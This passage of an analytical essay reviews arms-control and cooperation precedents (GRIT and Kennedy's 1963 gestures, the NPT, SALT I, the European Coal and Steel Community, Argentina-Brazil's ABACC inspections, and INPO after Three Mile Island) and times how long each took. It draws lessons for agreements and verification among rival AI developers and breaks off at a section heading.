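While the talks were stuck, the American psychologist Charles Osgood suggested another way to begin. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he argued that each side read the other's moves as hostile, so even a sincere offer looked like a trick. Under his strategy, known as GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), one side publicly announces a series of small concessions and says they are meant to reduce tension. It invites the other to respond in kind but doesn't specify how. It carries out each step on schedule, whether or not the other has promised anything, and chooses steps the other can verify. No step may weaken its ability to defend itself or retaliate. If the other side reciprocates, the next steps can be larger, and if it takes advantage, the first side responds firmly but no more than the offence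 requires.

In the game described earlier, each side may race only because it expects the other to. A side can try to change that expectation with small steps, and it loses little if the other side doesn't respond.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought that Kennedy had run something close to this experiment. At American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy called for a new attitude to the Cold War and pledged that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. *The Kennedy Experiment* (Etzioni 1970, first published in 1967) traces the exchange of gestures that followed. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Khrushchev praised it and said that he was halting production of strategic bombers. The test ban followed, and in October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union. Some gestures required little sacrifice, since both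 sides had recently finished long series of tests and bombers were losing importance to missiles. This is consistent with Osgood's theory, in which the first steps are supposed to change perceptions and not the military balance.

The order of events weakens the case that Kennedy's speech of June 1963 caused the thaw. Soviet negotiators had accepted the idea of a hotline in April, two months earlier. Kennedy announced in the speech that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed to meet in Moscow, so Khrushchev had accepted talks before he heard it. Burr and Montford credit the thaw to secret correspondence between the leaders as well as to the speech.

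The crisis may explain as much as the gestures do. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the limited test ban might never have happened without the shock of Cuba and Khrushchev's desperation to escape the cost of the arms race. Satellites may also have helped. The United States had been photographing Soviet territory from space since August 1960, and by 1963 it knew it was well ahead in long-range missiles, so Kennedy could make concessions at little risk.

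The best evidence for Etzioni's argument is that Khrushchev dropped his objection to a limited ban about three weeks after Kennedy's speech. The Cuban missile crisis had given him the same reasons to want a treaty eight months earlier, but he had kept refusing. Still, a single case isn't enough to separate the effect of the speech from that of the correspondence behind it. The Soviet test halt of March 1958 is also a reason for caution, because it too was a public concession that invited reciprocation. The United States and Britain kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed within months, although the halt put pressure on Washington that helped bring about the moratorium. Kennedy's gestures probably sped up a deal once both leaders wanted one, but there is little reason to think they would have worked in 1958.

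### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to agree on limiting other countries' nuclear weapons than on limiting their own. In December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously backed an Irish proposal for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States submitted a draft in August 1965, and the Soviet Union submitted its own a month later.

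Their main disagreement was over West Germany. The United States had proposed a nuclear-armed fleet that its European allies would help run, partly to keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb. The Soviet Union feared that the fleet would bring West Germany closer to one. After the United States abandoned the project, the two countries presented identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967. They left the article on inspections blank until January 1968. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970.

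Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each had to negotiate its own inspection agreement, and the first, with Finland, came into force in February 1972. Finke argues that fear of nuclear war led signatories to accept unprecedented international control. That is true of the countries without nuclear weapons, but the treaty did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to admit inspectors.

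*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that compares this treaty with the Baruch Plan. They say the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's terms because it saw them as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the later treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the weapons to themselves. The timing fits this explanation, although the treaty also required much less of the Soviet Union than Baruch's plan would have.

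### Satellites and SALT I

In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson proposed talks on limiting missile defences, which each side could try to overwhelm by building more missiles. American scientists had made the same argument for limits at a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, but had not convinced their Soviet colleagues. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still argued for missile defences when he met Johnson in June 1967. Soviet scientists who attended such meetings were later persuaded, and some of them advised their government, but the cost of the defences and the prospect of an American system probably influenced Soviet policy at least as much.

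The two governments announced in July 1968 that they would begin the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August, and Johnson called off the opening. The new president, Richard Nixon, then took time to review American policy. When the delegates met in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in land-based long-range missiles, whereas a freeze in 1967 would have left it well behind.

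The talks lasted 30 months and produced two agreements, both signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. A five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of land-based launchers for long-range missiles and capped the number on submarines.

Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side would use its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, to check compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's or to conceal weapons from them. Satellites could count missile silos because silos were large, stayed in one place and took many months to build. The Soviet Union had demanded a ban on spy satellites in the early 1960s but dropped it in 1963, when it was flying its own. During the talks the Soviet delegates were so reluctant to discuss their weapons that both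 sides worked from American figures for Soviet forces. The two countries also created a standing commission to deal with doubts about compliance.

Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. In April 1970 the United States, which was about to deploy missiles that could drop several warheads on separate targets, proposed banning them, with on-site inspection. The Soviet Union refused inspection and proposed banning production and deployment but not testing, which it needed to catch up with American technology. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the warheads on each missile, just as the 1963 test ban had left out underground tests. Both countries then added thousands of warheads while keeping to the freeze, much as naval powers had turned to building cruisers after the 1922 treaty limited battleships.

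### The four dates

| Step | Trigger | Talks open | Signature | First working checks | Months from trigger to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of atomic energy | August 1945: Hiroshima | June 1946 | None | None | None |
| Test moratorium | March 1958: Soviet halt | July 1958 | None (began November 1958) | None agreed | None |
| Hotline | October 1962: Cuban crisis | December 1962 | June 1963 | August 1963 (link in service) | 8 |
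| Limited test ban | March 1954: Bikini fallout | May 1955 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 113 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | December 1961: UN resolution | August 1965 | July 1968 | February 1972 | 79 |
| SALT I | January 1967: Johnson's proposal | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 64 |

For the test ban and SALT I, the date of the first check is the date the agreement took effect, because the instruments and satellites were already working. The choice of trigger changes the result most for the test ban. The time to signature is more than nine years if counted from the Bikini fallout, but less than ten months if counted from the Cuban crisis. The shorter figure is relevant to how fast rival AI developers can act after a scare, but only if they have already spent years working out what they could check.

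Starting SALT earlier would probably have saved less time than the 26-year total suggests. The United States had no dependable way to count Soviet missiles without inspectors until it obtained the first satellite photographs of Soviet territory, about 14 years after Baruch's speech. Another nine years passed before the Soviet Union had enough missiles to accept a freeze, and the negotiations then took two and a half years.

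## France, West Germany and the coal and steel community, 1950-1952

In August 1952 the High Authority of the new European Coal and Steel Community began to supervise the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. France had proposed the authority only 27 months earlier, five years after the end of a war in which Germany had occupied France.

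The coal and steel community resembled the plan Dean Acheson's committee drew up for atomic energy in 1946, since both put an industry needed for war under an international authority. The High Authority owned no mines or steelworks, but it could give orders directly to the companies that did. Unlike the Soviet Union in 1946, West Germany was occupied by Allied troops, and foreigners already controlled much of what its coal and steel companies could do.

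### A narrow proposal

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing all French and German coal and steel production under a High Authority whose decisions would bind both countries. Any other European country could join. The plan came from Jean Monnet, who ran France's industrial modernisation programme. His small group wrote it within a few weeks and showed it to few ministers. The historian Alan Milward notes that the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, heard about it from a private emissary before the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, did.

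In the text reproduced in the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, Schuman said that Europe would not be made all at once and that France wanted to act on "one limited but decisive point". He said joint production would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Neither country could easily rearm in secret if a common body knew where its steel was going.

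Coal and steel also suited a bargain because France and West Germany could each gain something without first settling a peace treaty or the future of the German army. France wanted German coal and feared competition from the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, while West Germany wanted Allied controls lifted.

### Accepting the principle first

Before talks began, France asked each government to declare publicly that it accepted a High Authority with binding powers. According to CVCE's *Negotiations on the ECSC Treaty* (1997), the five other governments that joined the talks agreed, though the Dutch had reservations. Schuman defended the haste when he opened the conference in Paris on 20 June, saying that good initiatives fail when governments spend too long consulting about them beforehand (speech reproduced on Schuman.info).

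British ministers had until 8 p.m. on 2 June to accept the plan, and they refused. The British Cabinet's *Conclusions of a meeting of the Cabinet* (1950) records their irritation at being given an ultimatum. They would not commit themselves before they knew what the plan might do to British industry, exports and employment, and they thought that joining with private doubts and leaving later would do more harm than staying out. Officials in Washington had some sympathy. The Otago Daily Times' *Schuman Plan* (1950) reported their view that Bevin should not have to accept the principle until the plan was more detailed.

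Monnet's method settled whether the authority's decisions would be binding, which was the question most likely to wreck the talks. It also kept out Britain, whose government was the most likely to reopen that question, but this left the Community without western Europe's largest steel producer. The Gisborne Herald (1950) estimated that the countries taking part made about 30 million of Europe's 45 million tons of steel a year. The Community could tolerate Britain's absence because British steelmakers could not gain a decisive advantage by staying outside, whereas a frontier AI developer might gain one by staying outside a pacing agreement.

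The method saved less time than Monnet had hoped. He wanted a treaty by the end of June 1950. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (1996), a study of French diplomacy, cites a press report in September that only technical matters remained, another in late October that the treaty was 80% finished, and an American official's report in late December that it was nearly complete. The delegations initialled the treaty on 19 March 1951, and ministers signed it in Paris on 18 April.

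The governments had accepted the principle of a High Authority but still argued about how far its powers should go. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg feared that it would interfere in sensitive national matters, so the negotiators spelled out its powers and added a council of ministers to balance it. Schuman had wanted a treaty in broad terms, with technical agreements to follow after ratification, but the negotiators produced 100 articles and a separate convention for the transition.

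### How the High Authority worked

Under the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), the High Authority had nine members, with no more than two from any country. The governments chose eight, who elected the ninth. Members served for six years and could not take instructions from any government. They could not have a financial interest in coal or steel during their term or for three years afterwards. They voted by majority, so no country had a veto over their decisions.

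The High Authority could demand information from any coal or steel company and send officials to verify it, with the powers that each country gave its own tax inspectors. A company that evaded these demands or knowingly gave false figures risked a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover, and a further penalty for every day the breach continued. Monnet did not assume French companies would be more honest than German ones, and once accused French steelmakers of submitting false production figures.

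Countries could no longer impose tariffs on each other's coal and steel or subsidise their own. The High Authority could set maximum or minimum prices, and large mergers needed its permission. In a slump it could impose production quotas if the council of ministers agreed. It could fine companies that exceeded their quotas up to the value of the excess output. In a serious shortage, if the ministers could not agree how to divide supplies among the countries, the High Authority could decide.

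The treaty forbade companies to agree among themselves to restrict production, investment or technical development, and the High Authority could fine them up to 10% of annual turnover for doing so. A similar rule would make it illegal for AI companies to agree privately to slow their research, even though a public authority with the right powers could order the same slowdown.

The High Authority funded itself with a levy on coal and steel production, so no government could cripple it by refusing to pay an annual contribution. The levy could not exceed 1% of average value unless two thirds of the council agreed. The Authority could also borrow money to lend to companies.

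The Community's response to violations was far more forgiving than grim trigger, in which one violation ends cooperation permanently. If a country broke the rules, the High Authority first gave it a deadline to comply. The country could appeal to the Community's court. If it lost or did nothing, the High Authority could, with the agreement of two thirds of the council, withhold money owed to it or allow the other members to take countermeasures.

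Three other institutions kept the High Authority in check:

- The court had seven judges. Governments and companies could ask it to annul a decision, usually within a month, but it could not normally overrule the High Authority's economic judgement. An appeal did not suspend the decision unless the court said so.
- The assembly had 78 members, initially drawn from national parliaments. It could dismiss the whole High Authority by a two-thirds vote of censure on its annual report.
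- The council consisted of one minister from each country. Its ordinary majorities had to include a country that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value, which in practice meant France or West Germany.

The coal and steel treaty ran for fifty years and gave members no right to withdraw, whereas Japan had only needed to give two years' notice to leave the Washington Naval Treaty.

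### Occupation, aid and American pressure

West Germany was not free to turn the plan down and run its heavy industry as it liked. It had become a state only in 1949, and the United States, Britain and France kept supreme authority over it through the Allied High Commission. Within days of his declaration, Schuman assured Acheson, by then secretary of state, and Bevin that West Germany could take part only under the commission's authority. The US State Department's *The United States Delegation at the Tripartite Foreign Ministers Meeting* (1950) records their conversation.

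An International Authority for the Ruhr, set up in 1949, already decided how much of the region's coal and steel Germany had to export. The Allies also limited German steel production. Adenauer could exchange these controls, which applied only to Germany, for rules that also bound France. By early 1951 the United States wanted the steel limits to end by the time West Germany ratified the treaty (US State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in France*, 1951). Without an agreement, Adenauer faced continued occupation controls, so even a demanding agreement was attractive to him.

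France also had less freedom than a great power normally would because it depended on Marshall aid, the American programme for rebuilding Europe that began in 1948. Pierre Uri, one of Monnet's advisers, wrote in 1948 that taking the money meant accepting American direction over investment and inflation. Aid to West Germany gave the United States influence there too, but Acheson expected the occupiers' strongest influence to last only another 18 months to two years. He wanted to use that time to tie West Germany to the West.

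Fear of the Soviet Union, which had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, gave all the governments involved a reason to hurry. North Korea invaded South Korea five days after the Paris talks opened, and the United States soon wanted German troops to help defend western Europe. But the Korean War also made West Germany harder to bargain with. In September 1950 *Le Monde* argued that the prospect of rearmament had strengthened West Germany's position.

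The most difficult dispute was over the Ruhr. French and American negotiators wanted to separate the steel companies from their coal mines and abolish the agency that sold the region's coal. In February 1951 Adenauer argued sharply about this with John McCloy, the American high commissioner. According to McCloy's report, quoted in an editors' note to *Aufzeichnung des Referenten Böker* (Böker, 1951), Ruhr steelmakers with their own mines could expand while a coal shortage held back everyone else. Adenauer replied that he might not get the treaty through parliament.

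The settlement allowed the steel companies about 25% of Ruhr coal, compared with 56% before 1939. The British Cabinet's *Organisation of the German Coal, Iron and Steel Industries* (1951) says McCloy's personal intervention apparently persuaded the German government and unions to give up the sales agency in stages. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* goes further, calling the Community the product of a bargain between West Germany and the United States rather than West Germany and France.

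American pressure helped to settle the Ruhr dispute and complete the agreement, but the United States had not designed the Community. Acheson (1950), in *The Secretary of State to the Acting Secretary of State*, insisted that the initiative was entirely French. He initially held back American approval because he feared a cartel or a French attempt to control the Ruhr.

Some of the time spent on the Ruhr was probably wasted. Shortly before the treaty took effect, Monnet was still asking for American and British pressure on West Germany over coal sales. The 1996 study concludes that the safeguards against a single sales agency and against steel companies owning mines proved unnecessary and unenforceable.

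### The European Defence Community

France tried the same approach with armies. On 24 October 1950 its prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army that would include German soldiers but no separate German army. The six governments signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to set the treaty aside.

| Stage | Coal and steel | Months after trigger | Defence | Months after trigger |
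|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 9 May 1950 | 0 | 24 October 1950 | 0 |
| Talks open | 20 June 1950 | 1 | February 1951 | 4 |
| Signature | 18 April 1951 | 11 | 27 May 1952 | 19 |
| Entry into force | 23 July 1952 | 26 | Never (rejected 30 August 1954) | None |
| First working checks | 10 August 1952 | 27 | None | None |

Ratifying the coal and steel treaty took 15 months, longer than negotiating it. The last date in the coal and steel column is when the High Authority started work. Under the *Convention containing the Transitional Provisions*, it could use its information-gathering powers immediately, but the common market opened only in February 1953 for coal and in May for steel. Ending the count there would make the transition about three years. Starting from an earlier trigger would make a smaller difference, unless that trigger were the end of the war. For example, the Parliamentary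 Assembly of the Council of Europe traces the idea to a call by its own economic committee in January 1950, four months before Schuman spoke.

The defence plan had the same six members, a French author and strong American encouragement, so those advantages were not enough by themselves. Pooling armies would have required France to give up much more. The coal and steel treaty gave France a say over the Ruhr and let West Germany escape controls it disliked, whereas under the defence treaty France would have lost independent command of much of its own army while West Germany regained soldiers.

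French leaders had doubts from the beginning. In January 1951 Pleven asked Washington to delay German rearmament until France had enough divisions to be the clear leader on land, according to Böker, a West German diplomat who visited the United States soon afterwards. Böker also found that senior American officials praised the European army in public but privately thought it premature and preferred to put German troops in NATO. In July McCloy reported in *The United States High Commissioner for Germany to the Secretary of State* (1951) that he had told Adenauer the Americans were disappointed by the slow progress in both France and West Germany.

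The long wait for ratification further hurt the treaty's chances. By the time the French parliament voted, Stalin had died and the fighting in Korea had stopped, so the Soviet threat seemed less urgent than it had in 1950. It is hard to know whether an earlier vote would have gone differently, since successive French governments had put it off partly because they expected to lose.

West Germany joined NATO in May 1955 with its own army, after promising not to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on its territory. The governments had settled on this looser arrangement within nine months of the French vote. It allowed them to get German troops without creating a common army, and France could keep its own army.

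### What equal rivals could learn

The 27 months that France and West Germany took are a poor estimate for two undefeated rivals. A government in West Germany's position might accept outside control of an industry because it does not fully control that industry itself. The United States and China would each be giving up control they have. The United States pressed France and West Germany to agree and could protect them if the agreement failed, but no stronger country could do the same for the United States and China. Competing AI companies in one country are closer to the coal and steel companies, because a government could impose a common authority on them.

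Some of Monnet's choices do not depend on a defeated partner. Rivals could start with one industry, require everyone in the talks to accept binding rules, and pay for inspections with a levy that no member can withhold. France also offered to put its own companies under the High Authority from the start, whereas the Baruch Plan would have had the Soviet Union open up first. An offer to accept the same limits at the same time would be easier for an equal to accept. Charles Kupchan's general theory of reconciliation begins with this sort of opening concession.

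These choices would probably shorten talks between rivals that already wanted a common authority, but there is much less reason to think they would make rivals want one. In the defence talks, France was the country with something to lose, and its parliament rejected the plan even after its own government had proposed it and signed the treaty.

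## Argentina and Brazil's mutual nuclear inspections, 1979-1994

In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to let a joint agency, ABACC, inspect all their nuclear plants. Both had secretly learned to enrich uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and had kept international inspectors out of their enrichment plants. Neither had defeated the other in war, and no stronger country guaranteed the deal, so they were closer to equal rivals than France and West Germany had been in 1950.

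The two governments negotiated the treaty in less than eight months, after eleven years of smaller steps. Counting only the negotiations would leave out those eleven years.

### The dam at Itaipu

Argentina and Brazil had competed for influence in South America since independence, though they last fought in the 1820s. Argentina began its nuclear programme in the 1950s, and Brazil soon followed. Carasales (1995), an Argentine ambassador, argues in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* that each country mainly wanted to keep up with the other and was less worried about its own security. Both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they thought unfair to countries without nuclear weapons.

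From 1967 Argentina and Brazil argued over the Paraná River, where Brazil and Paraguay planned a huge hydroelectric dam at Itaipu, a few kilometres upstream from Argentina. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015) used declassified documents to question retired officials from both countries, and found in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* that the two sides had drafted nuclear agreements four times between 1967 and 1979 without success. In August 1977 an American congressman, Paul Findley, suggested that the two countries give up nuclear explosives and inspect each other's plants. Brazil's foreign ministry dismissed the idea at once, but Argentine officials liked it and kept returning to it. When Brazil suggested nuclear cooperation in August 1979, Argentina replied that they had to settle the dispute over the dam first.

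Argentina and Brazil settled their dispute over the Itaipu dam on the Paraná River in October 1979. Argentina accepted the dam, and Brazil accepted Argentina as a party to the agreement on the river's use. Brazil's military president, João Figueiredo, had lived in Argentina as a child and wanted to end the dispute within his first year in office. In May 1980 he became the first Brazilian head of state to visit Argentina since 1935, and he and General Jorge Videla signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. It resembled agreements Argentina had with many other countries and did not provide for inspections, but the two nuclear agencies began to exchange information and consult each other.

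### Advance notice

In November 1983 Argentina announced it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a plant in Patagonia that it had kept secret. Its military government had told Brazil's president, Figueiredo, beforehand, and he sent his congratulations. Brazilian nuclear officials worked harder to catch up, but the news did not frighten Brazil's leaders. A diplomat at the Brazilian embassy had looked into the plant's energy supply and concluded it didn't have enough power to enrich uranium on a significant scale.

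Argentina's generals were about to give up power after losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. On 3 December 1983, days before the civilian president Raúl Alfonsín took office, Brazil's foreign minister suggested a joint promise not to build nuclear explosives, including "peaceful" ones, which are meant for uses such as civil engineering but are technically no different from bombs. According to the Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response*, Alfonsín accepted, but Brazilian officials had reservations about the promise's timing and how others might interpret it. The presidents never held the meeting at which they were supposed to make it.

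Brazil returned to civilian rule in March 1985 under José Sarney. That May, Argentina proposed mutual inspections, and Brazil replied that it needed to discuss the matter internally. In October a Brazilian military aircraft left its planned route and flew over Pilcaniyeu twice. When Alfonsín and Sarney met for the first time, at Foz do Iguaçu in November, Argentina proposed inspections again. Brazil refused, but the presidents declared that their nuclear programmes were peaceful and set up a joint working group. They put their foreign ministries in charge of the group instead of their nuclear agencies, and Carasales considers this an important reason for its success. Alfonsín also asked to see the Itaipu dam, to show that Argentina considered the dispute over it closed.

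### Visits to the secret plants

In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that Brazil had dug shafts for a nuclear test at Cachimbo, in the Amazon. Brazil told Argentina in an unofficial note that the shafts were for nuclear waste, and Argentina did not ask for more. According to the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, Alfonsín then invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu because he wanted greater openness and knew that the plant worried Brazil.

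Sarney went in July 1987. That September, he sent an envoy, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín that Brazil could now enrich uranium too, before he announced it publicly. Alfonsín visited Brazil's enrichment plant at Iperó in April 1988, and in November the two presidents visited Ezeiza, where Argentina was developing technology to extract plutonium from used fuel. After the Iperó visit, the working group became a permanent committee that met every 120 days.

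The visits showed that each president could open his country's most sensitive plants to a rival and his technical advisers, though a president can't measure a plant's uranium production by touring it. The head of Brazil's nuclear commission, Rex Nazareth, had advised Sarney not to invite Alfonsín in return because he expected demands for more openness to follow. He was right, but the demands took time. Carasales notes that the words "inspection", "control" and "safeguarding" did not appear in any document the two countries signed until 1989.

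Brazil's wish to catch up probably caused some of the delay. Ricupero later said that Brazil's nuclear establishment was very hard to persuade while Argentina was ahead. Once Brazil could enrich uranium too, "it was as if we had tied the game", and a freeze became easier. The Soviet Union also accepted a freeze on missile launchers only after it had roughly caught up. A trailing AI developer might refuse inspections for the same reason, even if the leader offered to open its own laboratories first.

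### How ABACC works

Carlos Menem succeeded Alfonsín in July 1989, and Fernando Collor succeeded Sarney in March 1990. In September 1990 Collor sealed one of the Cachimbo shafts and, in a speech at the United Nations, renounced peaceful nuclear explosions. On 28 November he and Menem met at Foz do Iguaçu and agreed to set up a common system to account for all their nuclear material. They also agreed to negotiate with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, fully into force in their countries.

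The bilateral treaty, signed in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991, banned all nuclear explosive devices and created ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Each government supplies inspectors, who inspect the other country's plants but work for ABACC rather than their own government. Carasales says that neither country would have accepted inspectors sent directly by the other.

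The inspectors compare each plant's records with what they find there. The basic calculation for any nuclear plant is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should have 110 kilograms left. If inspectors measure 107, they must decide whether measurement errors or material stuck in the equipment could explain the missing 3 kilograms. This accounting works only for plants that inspectors know about, so it helped that both countries had already revealed their secret enrichment plants. Inspectors at AI data centres would also need something they could count.

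ABACC, the agency run by Argentina and Brazil, could reassure each country about the other, but outsiders might still suspect the two of covering for each other. Both countries therefore signed a four-party agreement with ABACC and the IAEA in Vienna on 13 December 1991, which took effect in 1994. The IAEA now verifies the countries' nuclear material alongside ABACC, and inspectors from the two agencies audit plant records together. Argentina and Brazil accepted nearly the same obligations as countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though both still opposed the treaty. Argentina joined it in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

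By ABACC's own count, its inspectors had carried out 1,000 inspections by 2000 and 3,000 by 2018, which is more than 100 a year.

### Why they agreed

Cooperation began under military governments, which settled the dam dispute, signed the 1980 agreement and exchanged letters about Pilcaniyeu. Brazil was still under military rule when it suggested renouncing nuclear explosives. But the Foz do Iguaçu declaration, all the presidents' visits and every inspection came after both countries had civilian presidents. Alfonsín and Sarney each used nuclear diplomacy to assert more control over their armed forces. Sarney had become president by chance, because the president-elect, Tancredo Neves, died before taking office. Officials who knew both men doubted that Neves would have moved as fast.

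Both countries were also short of money. Alfonsín's government cut funding for nuclear work, and both finance ministries worried that the nuclear programmes discouraged foreign investment. In *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, Spektor (2015) thinks the changes of the 1980s depended on the armed forces and nuclear agencies accepting tighter budgets. But a government can cut a programme without letting a neighbour inspect it. The link may be that each country had often justified nuclear spending by the need to keep up with the other, so cuts were easier to defend once the rival had opened its plants.

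Outside pressure had mixed effects. A 1978 American law restricted nuclear exports to countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear plants. Argentina and Brazil responded by speeding up their enrichment work, partly in secret. Argentine officials said they built the Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant because the United States had suspended uranium supplies for a reactor Argentina was building in Peru. But resentment of the restrictions also gave the rivals a common cause, and Spektor says both came to see cooperation as protection against international demands.

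American policy later became more helpful. In January 1984 an American diplomat told Argentina that nuclear relations would improve if the two countries renounced nuclear explosives. The United States also encouraged mutual inspections and sometimes paid for Argentine and Brazilian experts to train together. Sarney has said the two countries succeeded "without international mediation". Americas Quarterly (2015) agrees that they did not need a mediator but credits Findley with being the first to propose mutual inspections.

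Carasales found no evidence that export restrictions were decisive, but he says that by 1990 both governments had realised other countries would not be satisfied without a system of verification. Outside pressure is therefore the best explanation for the IAEA's role, and probably for the move from visits to formal inspections. Menem also wanted close relations with Washington, which made some concessions easier for him.

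Trust between the nuclear agencies mattered most in the early years. *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina’s and Brazil’s Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* (Dunlap 2021) shows that nuclear officials made progress toward technical cooperation even during the dam dispute. The heads of the two nuclear commissions knew each other from the IAEA's board. Many of the scientists had trained together in Europe or the United States, and according to Spektor they never seriously considered that the other country might want a bomb. But Nazareth's advice to Sarney shows that nuclear officials who liked cooperation could still oppose openness. Presidents and foreign ministries pushed for openness instead.

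These causes had less to overcome than they would have in a real arms race. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concluded that the political rivalry never became a nuclear one. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has instead credited ABACC with helping to end "a potential disastrous nuclear arms race". The documents fit the workshop's conclusion better, although Mallea and colleagues warn that retired officials tended to describe cooperation as smoother than it was. Some people in Brazil did want a bomb. In September 1990 the science minister, José Goldemberg, revealed that the armed forces had given Collor a 50-page document with plans for a nuclear weapons programme. But those who wanted a bomb never prevailed, whereas frontier AI developers are already racing to build the systems that an agreement would have to restrain.

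### The four dates

| Stage | Date | Months after the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: settlement of the dam dispute | October 1979 | 0 |
| Formal talks open: Menem and Collor's declaration | 28 November 1990 | 133 |
| Signature of the bilateral treaty | 18 July 1991 | 141 |
| Entry into force | December 1991 | 146 |
| First working checks: ABACC inspections | By the end of 1992 | At most 158 |
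| Four-party agreement with the IAEA in force | 1994 | 171 to 182 |

About 94% of the time from trigger to signature passed before formal treaty talks began. A study of negotiating times would record this case as taking about eight months, or just over a year if it included the four-party agreement. Counting from the November 1985 working group would give more than five and a half years, but Brazil had agreed to that group as an alternative to inspections. The date of the first inspections is uncertain. Nuclear Engineering International says that reciprocal inspections began with the 1990 declaration, while ABACC's timeline places its first inspections after the agency's creation.

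The governments spent only part of the eleven years building trust. The Falklands War and two changes of regime took up much of their attention, and Brazil took almost four years to match Argentina's announcement about enrichment. Rivals with fewer distractions might need less time, but it is hard to say how much less. Argentina and Brazil could start giving advance notice and making visits years before Brazil was willing to discuss inspectors, because neither step required a treaty.

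## American nuclear operators after Three Mile Island, 1979

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Less than nine months later, in December, the companies that ran America's nuclear power plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. INPO's staff finished their first trial inspection within a year of the accident. France and West Germany, the fastest of the governments to set up a common authority with inspection powers, had taken 27 months.

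Companies in one country can avoid some of the delays that states face when they try to cooperate. No legislature had to approve the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and a federal regulator already had authority over every member. But the utilities that joined had little reason to race each other, so they are an imperfect guide to AI companies.

### From the accident to the first inspection

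Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, says the accident began at 4 a.m. on 28 March. Two weeks later President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission to investigate, chaired by Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College.

The companies started work before the commission had met. William Lee of Duke Power, INPO's first chairman, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in March 1980 that many people in the industry had realised in April and May 1979 that they needed to help each other focus on safety. He said they had wrongly assumed that a plant was safe if it complied with regulations (transcript in *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980).

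Four industry groups announced the institute on 28 June. Its organisers still had to convince some 250 chief executives and planned regional meetings to do so, according to *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives on Establishment of an Institute* (Mattson, 1979). On 5 September, Loftness (1979), of the industry's research institute, sent the regulator a draft plan.

The President's Commission, led by Kemeny, reported in October and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The companies had promised to do this four months earlier, so the report can't have given them the idea. But they may have hurried because they expected criticism, and the report probably helped to persuade reluctant executives.

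| Stage | Date | Months after the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: the accident | 28 March 1979 | 0 |
| Talks open within the industry | April-May 1979 | 1 to 2 |
| Founding of INPO (in place of a signature) | December 1979 | 9 |
| First working check: trial inspection | By 11 March 1980 | At most 12 |

By March 1980 INPO had a budget of $11 million for the year and 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from the industry. Of the 64 companies eligible to join, 54 had paid and none had refused. A share cost about $39,000. Each company paid one share to join, one for each site and half a share for each reactor, so a company with two reactors on one site owed about $117,000.

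The last date in the table makes INPO look more effective than it was. Its president, the retired admiral Eugene Wilkinson, told the regulator that his first teams would not be very qualified and were still working out what to look for. He had two teams and wanted 16 by the end of the year. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and it received more authority after a review by senior executives. The companies set up an inspectorate in nine months but took years to accept its judgement.

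### How INPO gets compliance

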